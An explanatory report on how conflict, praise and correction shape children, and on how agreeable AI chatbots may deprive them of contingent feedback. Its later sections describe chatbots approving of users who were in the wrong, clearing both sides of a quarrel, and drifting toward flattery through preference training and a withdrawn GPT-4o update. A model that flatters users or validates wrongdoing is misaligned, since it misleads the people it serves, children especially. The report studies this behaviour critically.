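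A count of conflicts can mean different things, depending on the relationship and the question researchers ask. *The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features in Self- and Other-Perceptions*, a study of adolescents, linked frequent conflict with parents to liking each other less, but frequent conflict with peers to seeing each other more. A high count may therefore be a bad sign at home but a sign of closeness between friends. Laursen and Hafen also point out that people report more conflict when asked about "disagreeing" than about "quarrelling" or "fighting", and that the two people involved often differ over whether they disagreed at all.

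Nobody can turn the curve in Adams and Laursen's results into a recommended number of arguments a week. Its turning point was the average for their sample, and another group of families would have a different average. A girl with a moderate number of conflicts with her mother may have many more with her father, brother and classmates, and Laursen and Hafen think the effects may add up.

### When conflict does harm

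There is more evidence that conflict can hurt children than that it helps them, though much of it is also correlational. In the Isle of Wight study, a British survey that Rutter and colleagues reported on in 1976, adolescents with psychiatric disorders were twice as likely as others to report serious altercations with their parents. Here too, the disorders may have caused some of the altercations.

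Laursen and Hafen describe several ways conflict could do damage. Anger sets off the body's fight-or-flight response and can keep blood pressure high for a long time. People brood on quarrels, which raises the risk of depression. Strong emotion also makes it harder to take in information, so a child who is being shouted at has trouble learning from what the other person is saying.

Coercion also tends to provoke more coercion. Suppose a mother orders her son to switch off a game. He yells, and she either yells louder or gives up. Both have practised trying to win by force, and their next argument is likely to start as heatedly as this one ended. Drawing on work by Patterson, Reid and Dishion, Laursen and Hafen write that when such exchanges become a family's habit, the child can fail to learn ordinary social skills, do badly at school, be unpopular with other children and fall in with delinquent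 ones.

Hostile conflict between siblings can have similar consequences. In Bank, Burraston and Snyder's study of adolescent boys, coercive conflict with a sibling was associated with peer problems at the time and predicted a faster increase in antisocial behaviour through early and middle adolescence. This qualifies the argument that sibling quarrels give children practice in understanding other minds. Siblings may also be among the worst partners for practising negotiation. *Conflict Resolution*, a study of 185 adolescents averaging 14 and a half years old, found that they used less effective ways of settling conflicts with siblings than with their mothers or fathers.

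How negative adolescents feel during conflicts with their mothers may matter more to the relationship than whether they compromise, as families are often advised to do. For *Youth Negative Affect Attenuates Associations Between Compromise and Mother–Adolescent Conflict Outcomes*, Laursen, DeLay and Richmond asked 271 adolescents about these conflicts at an average age of 11.6 and again a year later. Adolescents who compromised more also tended to have less negative feeling during conflicts. When the researchers analyzed both together, negative feeling predicted harm to the relationship, both at the time and a year later, and compromise added little to the prediction.

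On this evidence, a mother and daughter who argue good-humouredly and settle nothing may damage their relationship less than a pair who reach a fair agreement while furious. However, all the information came from the adolescents, and a daughter who is angry with her mother may also be quicker to say that a quarrel harmed the relationship. The study also didn't measure what the adolescents learned, and negotiation may still matter a great deal for learning to reason.

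The harms make it hard to say that children in general need more conflict. A boy whose parents enjoy arguing with him about politics might lose something if he took his opinions to a chatbot instead. But if a boy's older brother threatens him every day, he already has more conflict than is good for him. According to Laursen and Hafen's curves, each further quarrel with his brother would leave him worse off, though he might still benefit from disagreeing with someone kinder.

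### Mismatch and repair in infancy

Some psychologists trace the value of repair to the first months of life, long before a child can disagree in words. In *Critical processes for infant development*, Rose (2024) interviewed the American psychologist Edward Tronick, who began filming mothers and babies playing face to face when he worked at Harvard. Tronick expected a good pair to match each other's expressions nearly all the time, with the baby smiling when the mother smiled.

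Tronick found that mothers and babies matched each other only about 30% of the time on average. The rest of the time, one might look away while the other looked on, or the mother might smile while the baby's face was neutral. These mismatches were small, and the pair kept returning to a match, which Tronick calls repair. According to him, babies began almost half of the repairs, for example by turning back to look at the mother.

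Tronick thinks babies learn from these repairs. A mismatch is slightly stressful, and repair relieves the stress. After many repairs, a baby comes to expect that when something goes wrong with this person, it will come right again, and that he can help to fix it. Tronick saw babies' own efforts most clearly in his still-face experiment, in which a mother briefly looks at her baby without moving her face or responding. The baby becomes upset and looks away, but then often looks back and tries smiling again.

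If Tronick is right, babies whose mismatches are repaired promptly should develop better, and some findings fit this. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance*, a systematic review of research on mothers and infants, describes a study that measured how babies' bodies coped with the stress of the still face. Babies who coped well had repaired mismatches during ordinary play about once every six seconds, and the others about once every ten. The review also reports that depressed mothers and their babies repaired fewer mismatches and took longer to return to a shared happy state. But coping well may explain the quick repair, because a baby who handles stress well may be easier to re-engage.

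### Is middling responsiveness best?

Tronick's work raises the question of how closely a mother should follow her baby's signals. One hypothesis is that babies are most likely to become securely attached when their mothers follow these signals moderately closely. A mother who hardly reacts to changes in her baby's expression may be withdrawn, while one who reacts to every small change may leave the baby no room to calm himself or take the lead.

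Researchers usually assess attachment with the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure in which the mother twice leaves a one-year-old for a few minutes and comes back. When she returns, a securely attached child calms down and goes back to playing, an avoidant child keeps away from her, and a resistant child seeks comfort but pushes it away. Psychologists worry most about disorganised children, whose behaviour is contradictory or fearful, because they tend to have more behaviour problems later.

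For *The origins of 12-month attachment* (2010), Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues filmed 132 mothers playing with their four-month-old babies in a large American city. Eighty-four pairs returned for the Strange Situation at 12 months. Most of the mothers who dropped out had gone back to work. The researchers coded the films second by second for gaze, facial expression, touch and position. They then measured how far each partner's behaviour followed from the other's a moment before, and how steady each partner's own behaviour was.

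The results only partly supported the hypothesis, and supported it more for babies than for mothers. Babies who later proved resistant followed changes in their mothers' faces more closely than secure babies did, but responded less to their mothers' touch. How closely mothers followed their babies, the subject of most earlier research, had the least to do with attachment. When Beebe and colleagues compared all the insecure babies with the secure ones, they found no difference in any of their eight tests of mothers' responsiveness. When they compared resistant and disorganised babies separately with secure ones, they found a difference in two of 16 tests. In both, the mothers of disorganised babies were less responsive, so these tests gave no evidence that a mother could respond too much.

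With 84 pairs and over a hundred tests, the study could easily have missed real effects and produced some false ones. *Testing the mid-range model* (Mitsven, Prince and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample of 625 pairs and tested directly for a curve. The data came from an American study of children, some of whom had been exposed to drugs before birth. Nearly two-thirds of the families lived below the poverty line. The researchers measured responsiveness at four months, using play and a still-face episode, and attachment at 18 months.

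Mothers who responded either very little or very strongly were more likely to have babies who developed disorganised attachment. The result held when the researchers removed 16 pairs with extreme scores. But mothers' responsiveness did not differ between secure and insecure babies, and babies' responsiveness to their mothers did not predict attachment. The results therefore do not support the best-known form of the hypothesis, that moderate responsiveness leads to secure attachment. They do support a narrower version, that both extremes go with disorganised attachment, though only 57 of the babies had disorganised attachment.

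None of this means a mother can be too sensitive. Mitsven and colleagues distinguish responsiveness, meaning how closely her expression follows the baby's from second to second, from sensitivity, which is a general judgement of her warmth and attention to the baby's needs. High sensitivity remains the most consistent predictor of secure attachment.

The infant studies bear on the worry about agreeable chatbots only by analogy. A chatbot that agrees with everything a child says can resemble a mother who reacts to every small change in her baby's expression. But a four-month-old who looks away from his mother is not contradicting her, and she is not refusing him anything or asking him to reconsider. *Mutual positive engagement with mother is uniquely associated with increases in human infant heart rate variability* reports that the most common state in ordinary play was a mother looking happy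 while her baby looked neutral. Researchers count this as a mismatch, but it is hardly a disagreement. The studies measured the timing of facial expressions and touch, and they tested its link with attachment, not with how well children later handle disagreement. At most they suggest that two people can be mismatched much of the time and still have a good relationship.

### How openly children may disagree

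Families and cultures also differ in how openly they expect children to disagree with adults. One father sees an argument about bedtime as spirited and another sees it as insolent, so the same calm objection could begin a constructive conflict in one home and a coercive one in the other.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Conflict in the Workplace* describes a survey of 136 American, 80 Korean and 56 Chinese students at a business school in the American Midwest. The Americans were much less likely than the others to believe that personal conflict within a team must harm its performance. People from cultures with such different views of conflict may well teach their children different things about it, but the survey didn't cover children.

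A Vietnamese study of secondary-school students, *Parent-adolescent conflict*, found no link between how often they had conflicts with their parents and how well they did at school, though the researchers had expected one. A simple test would miss a pattern in which grades first rise with conflict and then fall, so the result does not necessarily contradict Adams and Laursen. Students with better-educated parents reported slightly more conflict (a correlation of 0.14), perhaps because these parents tolerate more argument or push harder about homework.

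These differences matter most at the low end of Laursen and Hafen's curve, where they expect a child with no conflicts to suffer because she must be hiding what she wants. But in a family where children get their way by hinting, or by asking a grandmother to speak for them, a girl might make her wishes clear without ever openly contradicting her parents.

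## What do praise and correction teach, and what happens when approval is constant?

A child who seldom hears open contradiction can still learn what other people think of her behaviour from a friend's laugh, a grandmother's thanks or a silence at the dinner table, as long as these responses depend on what she did. Responses of this kind are called contingent feedback. For example, a girl can learn which behaviour her mother prefers if her mother smiles when she shares and frowns when she grabs. She may enjoy getting a smile both times, but it won't help her learn the difference.

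### A simple measure of contingency

A rough measure of how much someone's approval depends on the child's conduct is the share of good acts they approve of minus the share of bad acts they approve of. Someone who approved of every good act and no bad one would score 1, and someone who approved equally often of both would score 0. The percentages in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that half of the child's acts are good.

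| | Approves after good conduct | Approves after bad conduct | Score | Chance that an approved act was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 85% | 20% | 0.65 | 81% |
| AI companion | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 51% |

Before anyone responds, there is a 50% chance that a given act was good. The parent's approval raises that chance to 81%, but the companion's raises it only to 51%, so the child learns almost nothing from the companion's approval. She could learn more from its disapproval, since two-thirds of the acts it disapproved of would be bad, but it would disapprove of only one bad act in ten.

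A low score can also come from too little praise. A grandfather who approved of 10% of good acts and 5% of bad ones would also score 0.05, and his constant disapproval would be as poor a guide as the companion's constant praise. The score also leaves out how warm people are and how well they explain themselves. Someone also has to decide which acts were good, which is hard from the child's account alone.

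### Compton and Nagendran's argument

Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, argue that sycophantic chatbots deprive young people of information they need. They start from B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act make a person more or less likely to repeat it. People learn to apologise, joke, disagree and confide partly by seeing how others react. General rules aren't enough, because an apology can mend a friendship or make things worse depending on its timing and wording. Someone who practises on a chatbot that approves of every attempt cannot tell which ones would have worked. Compton and Nagendran think this matters most in adolescence, when people are refining how they handle conflict, rejection and closeness.

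They consider warmth and validation the right response in many situations, but they object to a system that gives the same approval whatever the user does. Such a system also makes deserved praise less useful. If a girl drafts a good apology and the chatbot calls it wonderful, she can't tell from that praise whether it is better than the bad apology the chatbot called wonderful last week.

Compton and Nagendran imagine a user who tells an AI, "You didn't do a good job on that." A sycophantic system would agree, apologise and thank the user. A contingent one would explain that the comment is hard to act on and ask what went wrong, as a colleague might. Neither reply is harsh, but the user learns only from the second that the criticism was too vague.

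Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data. They propose a way to build contingent systems, but say it is an open question whether the feedback would improve how people treat each other or only teach them to please the AI. They also warn that such a system might criticise too much, or mistake a culture's way of speaking for bad behaviour.

In the fort example, the boy's reaction the next day could show the girl that the chatbot was wrong to approve, unless the chatbot had convinced her that his anger only proved her right.

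### Praise for ability and praise for effort

The best-known experiments on praise compare telling children that they are clever with telling them that they worked hard. For *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), Mueller and Dweck gave 128 American children, most of them aged ten or eleven, ten visual puzzles. They told all the children that they had done very well. They then told some, "You must be smart at these problems," told others, "You must have worked hard at these problems," and gave the rest no further praise.

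The children then chose what kind of problem they wanted to work on. Of those praised for intelligence, 67% chose problems that would let them do well or look smart over problems they would learn a lot from. Only 8% of those praised for effort did so, and the children who heard neither kind of praise split evenly.

All the children then tried a much harder set and heard that they had done a lot worse. On a third set, as easy as the first, the children praised for intelligence solved an average of 0.92 fewer problems than they had at the start, while those praised for effort solved 1.21 more. The gap between the two groups is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large given that the praise differed by only one sentence. Mueller and Dweck argue that children who are told they succeeded because they are smart conclude, when they fail, that they are not smart.

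Other researchers have had trouble replicating this effect, though one that large should be easy to find again. Li and Bates (2019), in *You can’t change your basic ability, but you work at things*, report three studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. In the first, which copied the original closely, they found a barely significant effect on scores after failure (p = .049) and none on any of the eight measures of motivation and of how children explained their failure. In the other two, they found no effect on scores.

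In *Effects of praise and "easy" feedback on children's persistence and self-evaluations*, Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues (2024) tested 150 American children, about eight years old, on puzzles. Their preregistered comparison found no difference after failure between children told they must be good at puzzles and children told they must have worked hard. In a further analysis, not planned as a main test, praise for hard work led to more persistence than no praise (by 0.61 standard deviations). Each of the five feedback groups had only about 30 children, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of praise.

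Praise for effort may therefore help a little, but the evidence no longer supports a strong claim that praising ability does harm. The original experiment still matters for chatbots because it showed that ten-year-olds can take an adult's praise at face value when they have no way to check it. The children had solved about half of the first ten problems on average, but the experimenters told all of them that they had a really high score. The children generally accepted the explanation that came with the praise, whether it credited their intelligence or their effort.

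In these experiments, the praise followed an apparent success. A companion that always approves would also praise children after they had done something badly. *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise*, a study of young children, found that praise for effort after a failure could lower their motivation, depending on how well they understood other people's minds. The researchers suggest that some children took the praise to mean that adults were satisfied with their work, and saw less reason to try something harder.

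### Inflated praise

Praise can also be too strong for what the child did. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues), Dutch and American researchers counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect".

Adults give more inflated praise to children who seem to think badly of themselves. When 712 adults, nearly all of them Dutch, wrote down how they would praise imaginary children, 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem. The researchers saw the same tendency when they filmed 114 parents giving their own children maths exercises at home.

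To test the effects of inflated praise, researchers asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a science museum to copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then received a note from a made-up "professional painter". The note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful" or "beautiful", or contained no comment on it. The children then chose between drawing easy pictures and drawing difficult ones that they would learn more from.

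Children with low self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures when their work was called "incredibly beautiful" than when it was called "beautiful", while children with high self-esteem chose more. Brummelman and colleagues think that extravagant praise sets a standard that insecure children fear they won't meet next time. The harm was clear only among children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, which would be about one child in ten if the scores followed a bell curve. Averaged over all the children, the kind of praise made no difference.

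A later experiment partly supports the idea. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, 200 children did a virtual reality task while their parents watched. Halfway through, the parents said "You did well!", said "You did incredibly well!", or gave no praise. Modest praise led children with low self-esteem to explore more, while inflated praise did not. But modest praise discouraged children with high self-esteem.

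This evidence matters for AI companions because unhappy children may be the most likely to confide in them. A system could adjust its praise to a child who says she is useless at everything, but if it adjusted as the Dutch adults did, it would use more superlatives and might make her more cautious.

Parents can give a child plenty of affection without inflated praise. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye* describes a study that followed children who were 7 to 11 at the start. Those whose parents considered them more special and deserving than other children became more narcissistic over time, but their self-esteem was no higher. Children with warm parents had higher self-esteem. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that some children gave their parents reasons to see them as special.

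### Do young children discount constant praise?

Children may learn to ignore someone who praises everything. If so, an AI companion that did this would soon lose its influence and be much less worrying. The best evidence that children learn to discount such praise comes from preschoolers.

*Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of four- and five-year-olds at an American university preschool. Forty of the children traced two shapes, and the experimenter put the tracings away in envelopes. The children then watched videos of two teachers judging six tracings by a boy called Johnny, three good and three obviously bad. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other said it only about the good ones and called the bad ones "okay" in an equally friendly voice. On the measure described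 above, the first teacher scored 0 and the second scored 1.

The experimenter then told the children that each teacher had called one of the children's own tracings great. When asked which tracing was their best, 72.5% picked the one the selective teacher had praised. Another 40 children watched the same videos and said which teacher was trying to be nice, and 82.5% picked the one who praised everything. So most of these children seemed to understand that someone can be nice without being a good judge.

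Asaba and colleagues also tested whether the children had simply trusted the teacher who praised less often. They replaced the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the bad tracings, so that both teachers praised equally often. Of 24 four-year-olds, 75% still trusted the teacher whose praise matched the quality of the work.

If a four-year-old can discount a teacher's praise after hearing her judge six tracings, a ten-year-old might well discount a chatbot's after a few months. But the experiment made discounting unusually easy, because anyone could see that Johnny's bad tracings had missed the line. A girl who asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her friend isn't sure of the answer, and if she can't tell which of her acts were bad, she can't tell when the chatbot has praised a bad one. Asaba and colleagues say that children could judge the teachers only because they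 could judge the tracings. The children also saw the teachers judge somebody else's work, and children tend to be too optimistic about their own.

They also saw a good judge and a bad one close together, which may matter a great deal to younger children. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) had children rate a teacher who left out useful information. Six- and seven-year-olds rated this teacher lower than a fully informative one whichever they saw first, but four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the informative teacher first. A child who confides mainly in a chatbot may lack the comparison that her parents' honest opinions would provide.

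Other studies found children more willing to trust people who praise. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, showed 169 kindergarten children aged three to six a cartoon in which one teacher praised a boy and gave him prizes, while another only remarked that he had finished. The children preferred to ask the first teacher for the names of unfamiliar objects, and to believe her answers. The youngest showed the strongest preference, although the difference between age groups disappeared under a stricter statistical test. The study shows that praise and prizes can win a young child's trust on unrelated subjects. It does not contradict the tracing experiment, because the boy had completed every activity and may have deserved the praise.

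Older children also draw conclusions from praise, sometimes unflattering ones. In *You did incredibly well!*, 79% of children aged 10 to 13 thought a pupil whom the teacher had praised extravagantly was less smart than one who had received modest praise. Those children were judging other pupils, whereas in *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* (2026), a virtual teacher praised the participants themselves. Across two experiments with 437 children aged 7 to 13, praise did not make them feel less smart. The second experiment suggested that they took it as a sign that the teacher liked them.

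That result suggests that children may keep returning to a chatbot even if they see through its flattery. The girl might stop trusting its judgment of her quarrels and still go back because it seems to like her. Children may also miss the flattery, since even the adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiments could not spot it.

### Authoritative parenting

Parents who want to avoid both flattery and harshness often hear that they should be authoritative. The American psychologist Diana Baumrind introduced the term in the 1960s for parents who are warm but also make demands, enforce them and explain their reasons. Authoritarian parents make demands with less warmth and expect obedience with little discussion. Permissive parents are warm but demand little. Of the three, permissive parents most resemble an agreeable chatbot, though even they are sometimes unavailable and sometimes lose their temper.

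An authoritative father who hears about the fort might tell his daughter that he can see why she was cross, but that she still has to give her friend a fair chance. He might add that the boy can't show he will be careful if she never lets him in. She may argue with her father, and he may change his mind about what is fair.

Many studies link authoritative parenting to better outcomes, but the links are weak. *Associations of parenting dimensions and styles with externalizing problems of children* (2017) combined 1,435 studies of aggression, rule-breaking and similar behaviour in children and adolescents. Authoritative parenting and warmth were associated with fewer of these problems, but the associations were small or very small. Permissive, neglectful and authoritarian parenting were associated with more problems. Harsh control had the strongest associations.

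School results show a similar pattern. *Annual Research Review*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, gives a correlation of 0.14 between parental warmth and achievement among children averaging 13 years old, so differences in warmth account for about 2% of the differences in achievement. The correlation was 0.11 for giving children some independence and −0.16 for harsh control.

As with family conflict, some of the difference between families may come from the children, since it is easier to reason patiently with a child who listens. Experiments that change what parents do would provide better evidence. According to the German review *Elternverhalten als Schutzfaktor gegen aggressives und oppositionelles Verhalten der Kinder?*, the associations are small in ordinary families, but parent training can be expected to have large effects if a child already has serious behaviour problems and the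 parents lack skills. But training programmes teach several things at once, so their success doesn't show that demands, reasons or warmth caused the improvement.

The benefits may not be the same everywhere either. *Raising Children with Poor School Performance* notes that much of the evidence for authoritative parenting comes from middle-class European-American families. According to *The Good Enough Parenting early intervention schema therapy based program*, a meta-analysis of 428 studies found more similarities than differences between ethnic groups and regions. Still, authoritative parenting was more strongly associated with school achievement in white American families than in Asian minority families.

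The research offers modest support for parents combining warmth with demands, and somewhat stronger support for avoiding harshness. It cannot show that a warm chatbot would harm a child by making no demands, especially if her parents already expect a lot of her.

### When parents accommodate a child's anxiety

Research on anxious children gives a clearer example of how help that feels kind can keep a problem going. Family accommodation means changes parents make to their routines or behaviour to ease a child's anxiety. A father might sit by his son's bed every night because the boy is afraid to fall asleep alone. The boy calms down, and so does the father. But the boy never learns that he could have managed by himself, and the next night he is just as frightened and needs his father again. The 15-year-old who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK may have been in a similar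 cycle.

Accommodation is common among fathers of children with anxiety disorders as well as among mothers, on whose reports most of the research relies. A treatment called SPACE, or Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, tries to reduce it. The therapist works only with the parents. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes how the treatment proceeds over 12 weekly sessions of an hour:

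1. The parents discuss the child's problems and learn why accommodation may maintain them.
2. They practise responses that acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope with it.
3. They choose one accommodation to change and make a detailed plan.
4. They tell the child about the plan in a letter, then keep to it.
5. Once they have reduced that accommodation, they choose another.

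In a randomised trial, SPACE reduced children's anxiety as much as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with the children, according to *Mindful Parenting Group Intervention for Parents of Children with Anxiety Disorders*. The trial was a noninferiority trial, designed to test whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a margin set in advance. CBT is a demanding comparison because it is a leading treatment for childhood anxiety, though up to 40% of children improve little with it.

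Other evidence is weaker. *Tele-SPACE* reports that children's anxiety and mothers' accommodation fell after 50 mothers took part in online groups, but it had no comparison group, and some of the children might have improved anyway. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* notes that adding parents to a child's own CBT has not improved short-term results.

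The main trial supports the idea that parents can help an anxious child by changing their own responses. It doesn't show that withdrawing accommodation is enough, because the parents also learned to be more supportive. And the children had anxiety disorders, so the results may not apply to ordinary nerves before a test, let alone to a child who wants to hear that she won an argument.

In their new responses, the parents acknowledge the fear without giving in to it. A mother can tell her son she knows he is terrified of the dog next door, but stop crossing the road to avoid it.

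### What makes correction helpful

A child can use a correction only if she can tell what it refers to. If she hears "You were horrible today," she has to guess what she did wrong. "You told him he always wrecks things, and then he went and sat by himself" tells her what she did and what happened next. Compton and Nagendran want praise to be equally specific, such as telling someone that an apology works because it names the hurt without explaining too much.

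Correction should also be proportionate to the act. Compton and Nagendran say that a small mistake should not set off a dramatic response, and the evidence on harsh control is another reason for restraint. If a father reacts as strongly when his daughter interrupts him as he would if she stole a bicycle, she learns little about which is worse, and she may stop telling him things.

There is some reason to praise or criticize what a child did instead of the child's character, though the failed replications weaken the case. Corpus and Lepper (2007) describe an experiment by Kamins and Dweck in which kindergarten children imagined succeeding at a task and then failing at others. Those praised as people showed more helplessness after the imagined failures than those praised for how they went about the task. Criticism of an act is also easier to respond to, since the girl can let her friend into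 the fort tomorrow but can't change her character that quickly.

Finally, a child has to trust the person correcting her, and that trust should depend partly on whether the person is usually right. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, had preschoolers choose between believing a familiar teacher and an unfamiliar one, then showed them which was more accurate. Four- and five-year-olds then trusted the familiar teacher even more if she had been the more accurate one, and less if she hadn't. Three-year-olds kept trusting her almost regardless of her mistakes.

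## Why do chatbots agree so readily, and what rules apply when the user is a child?

The AI companion in the earlier table approved of nine bad acts in ten, a figure invented for the example. Researchers have measured how often real chatbots approve of conduct that people condemn. They sent written questions to AI models and graded the replies, so their results describe the models, not their users. Most of the questions came from internet users who were probably adults.

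### How often models side with the user

In their first study, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then used another AI model to judge whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

| What the models received | Number | How often people approved | How often the models approved |
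|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | "48% more" than people |
| Posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | Not compared | 47% |

Overall, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Children of the Digital Age's *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026), an article on an Irish online-safety site, treats this as a relative figure, meaning 149 approvals from the models for every 100 from people. If that natural reading is right, the models approved in about 58% of the requests for advice.

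But the 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87% for general advice. The chart of the results labels each model with its difference from the human rate, even for the Reddit posts. The human rate there is zero, and no percentage increase on zero can produce 51%.

The Reddit result is easier to interpret. The human rate is zero only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers had lost the vote. The models sided with the writer in about half of these cases. Like the models, the voters had heard only the writer's side, so they may have been wrong about some cases. Still, they voted against people who had told the story in their own way.

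The other two rates count only replies that took a side. The 47% for harmful acts is therefore a share of those replies (1,432 for a typical model), not of all the harmful acts the models read about.

### Newer models, and the apps people use

All 11 of those models are now old. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four later ones: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

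Klem and Peters also used the Reddit forum. They took 1,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote and checked whether each reply comforted the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account of events. Any of these can be reasonable, since validating a person is different from approving of what they did.

A stricter test used another 1,000 conflicts. The model received each conflict twice, once as told by the person the community had cleared and once as told by the person at fault, and gave a one-word verdict each time. Klem and Peters counted the model as morally sycophantic if it cleared both people. In one of their examples, a 15-year-old is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. The model cleared the 15-year-old. It also cleared the mother when she described the same evening as a much-needed night out with colleagues.

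DeepSeek cleared both people in 43% of conflicts when Klem and Peters used its ordinary chat website, and in 82.3% when they used the API, which software developers use to connect to the model. These rates limit how informative its approval can be. On the earlier measure of contingency, where the invented parent scored 0.65, DeepSeek could score at most 0.57 through the website and at most 0.18 through the API.

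The models were generally more sycophantic in their consumer versions than through the API, although DeepSeek's verdicts were an exception. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high in the consumer version, which would raise a rate of 30% to 76%. A company can add hidden instructions, memory and filters to its consumer version, and Klem and Peters suspect that instructions to be warm and supportive explain part of the gap. A review they cite found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had relied mainly on the API. Children mostly use the consumer versions, so those studies may understate how much chatbots agree with children.

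It is unclear whether chatbots are becoming less sycophantic. In a study that Klem and Peters describe, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI model play users in long conversations with ChatGPT and scored how strongly the replies praised the user. The average score fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with the later GPT-5. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models from several developers and reports no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

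Rankings also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. Gemini was the most sycophantic of several models on one test of explicit agreement with factual claims, but the least on the test that Klem and Peters adapted. A developer could stop its model from praising users excessively and still leave it taking the user's side in every quarrel.

### How preference training rewards agreement

Developers do not need to want a flatterer in order to train one. Preference training can turn a slight human taste for agreement into a strong habit:

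1. A model writes two replies to the same message, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such choices.
2. They train a reward model, which predicts which reply people would prefer and gives each reply a score.
3. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely.
4. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the way it wrote before.

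The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two replies with the same score each have a 50% chance of being the favourite. Raising one reply's score raises its chance, which depends only on the gap between the two scores.

Suppose a chatbot could give two equally well-written replies to the girl's message about the fort. One tells her she was right to send her friend away, and the other asks what he did next. If raters prefer the approving reply 55% of the time, the formula scores it about 0.2 higher, because the natural logarithm of 55/45 is about 0.2.

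If training finds the best balance between the score and the penalty, it multiplies the odds of the approving reply by exp(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result for a chatbot that gave each reply half the time before training.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of approving replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

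The raters were nearly evenly split, but with a weak penalty the chatbot would almost always tell the girl she was right, because training pushes it towards whatever scores best rather than towards reproducing the raters' split.

Real replies differ in many ways, and raters may mark down an agreeable reply that contains an obvious mistake. The same arithmetic would amplify a slight preference for honest disagreement. But people do seem to prefer agreement. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, analysed human choices of this kind and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred sycophantic replies.

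Raters have few ways to check personal advice. They have never met the girl's friend, and they choose between the replies before anyone can know whether she and the boy made up.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Users posted screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication.

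OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead.

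The episode fits the preference-training account well, though OpenAI changed several things at once and could say only what it believed the cause was. It also shows that a company can make a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people noticeably more flattering in one update, and less flattering again a few days later.

### Warmth, memory and personalisation

Training a model to be warm can make it more agreeable even if nobody rewards agreement. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to reply more warmly and compared them with the originals. Children of the Digital Age reports that the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher across the tasks. The warmer models were also about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to agree with a user's false belief. If an original model agreed with 20% of false beliefs, for example,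 its warmer version would agree with about 28%.

An earlier version of the study found that the problem was worst when the user sounded sad. A child who confides in a companion after a quarrel may well sound sad. But the tests covered factual questions, including medical ones, and did not measure whether the warmer models were more likely to excuse unkind behaviour.

The study suggests that ordinary training alone does not separate warmth from agreement, perhaps because kind people so often agree in the texts that models learn from. It does not rule out that developers could separate the two by training for both warmth and accuracy.

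A chatbot may agree more when it remembers its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compares replies with and without material from earlier conversations. Adding this material tended to increase agreement, though not in GPT 5.1. In some models, invented conversations had a similar effect to the user's own, so the agreement did not always depend on anything the model had learned about the user. Instructions to personalise replies may have mattered more.

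Companion apps often combine a warm manner, a long memory and personalisation. If each makes the chatbot slightly more agreeable, a child who has used one for months could encounter more agreement than these tests suggest, because most of the tests used a single message in a new conversation.

### Do chatbots flatter children more than adults?

Nobody has established whether chatbots flatter children more than adults, and the closest existing tests measure other things. A simple test would send a model the same account of a quarrel many times, changing only the user's stated age, and count how often it approved.

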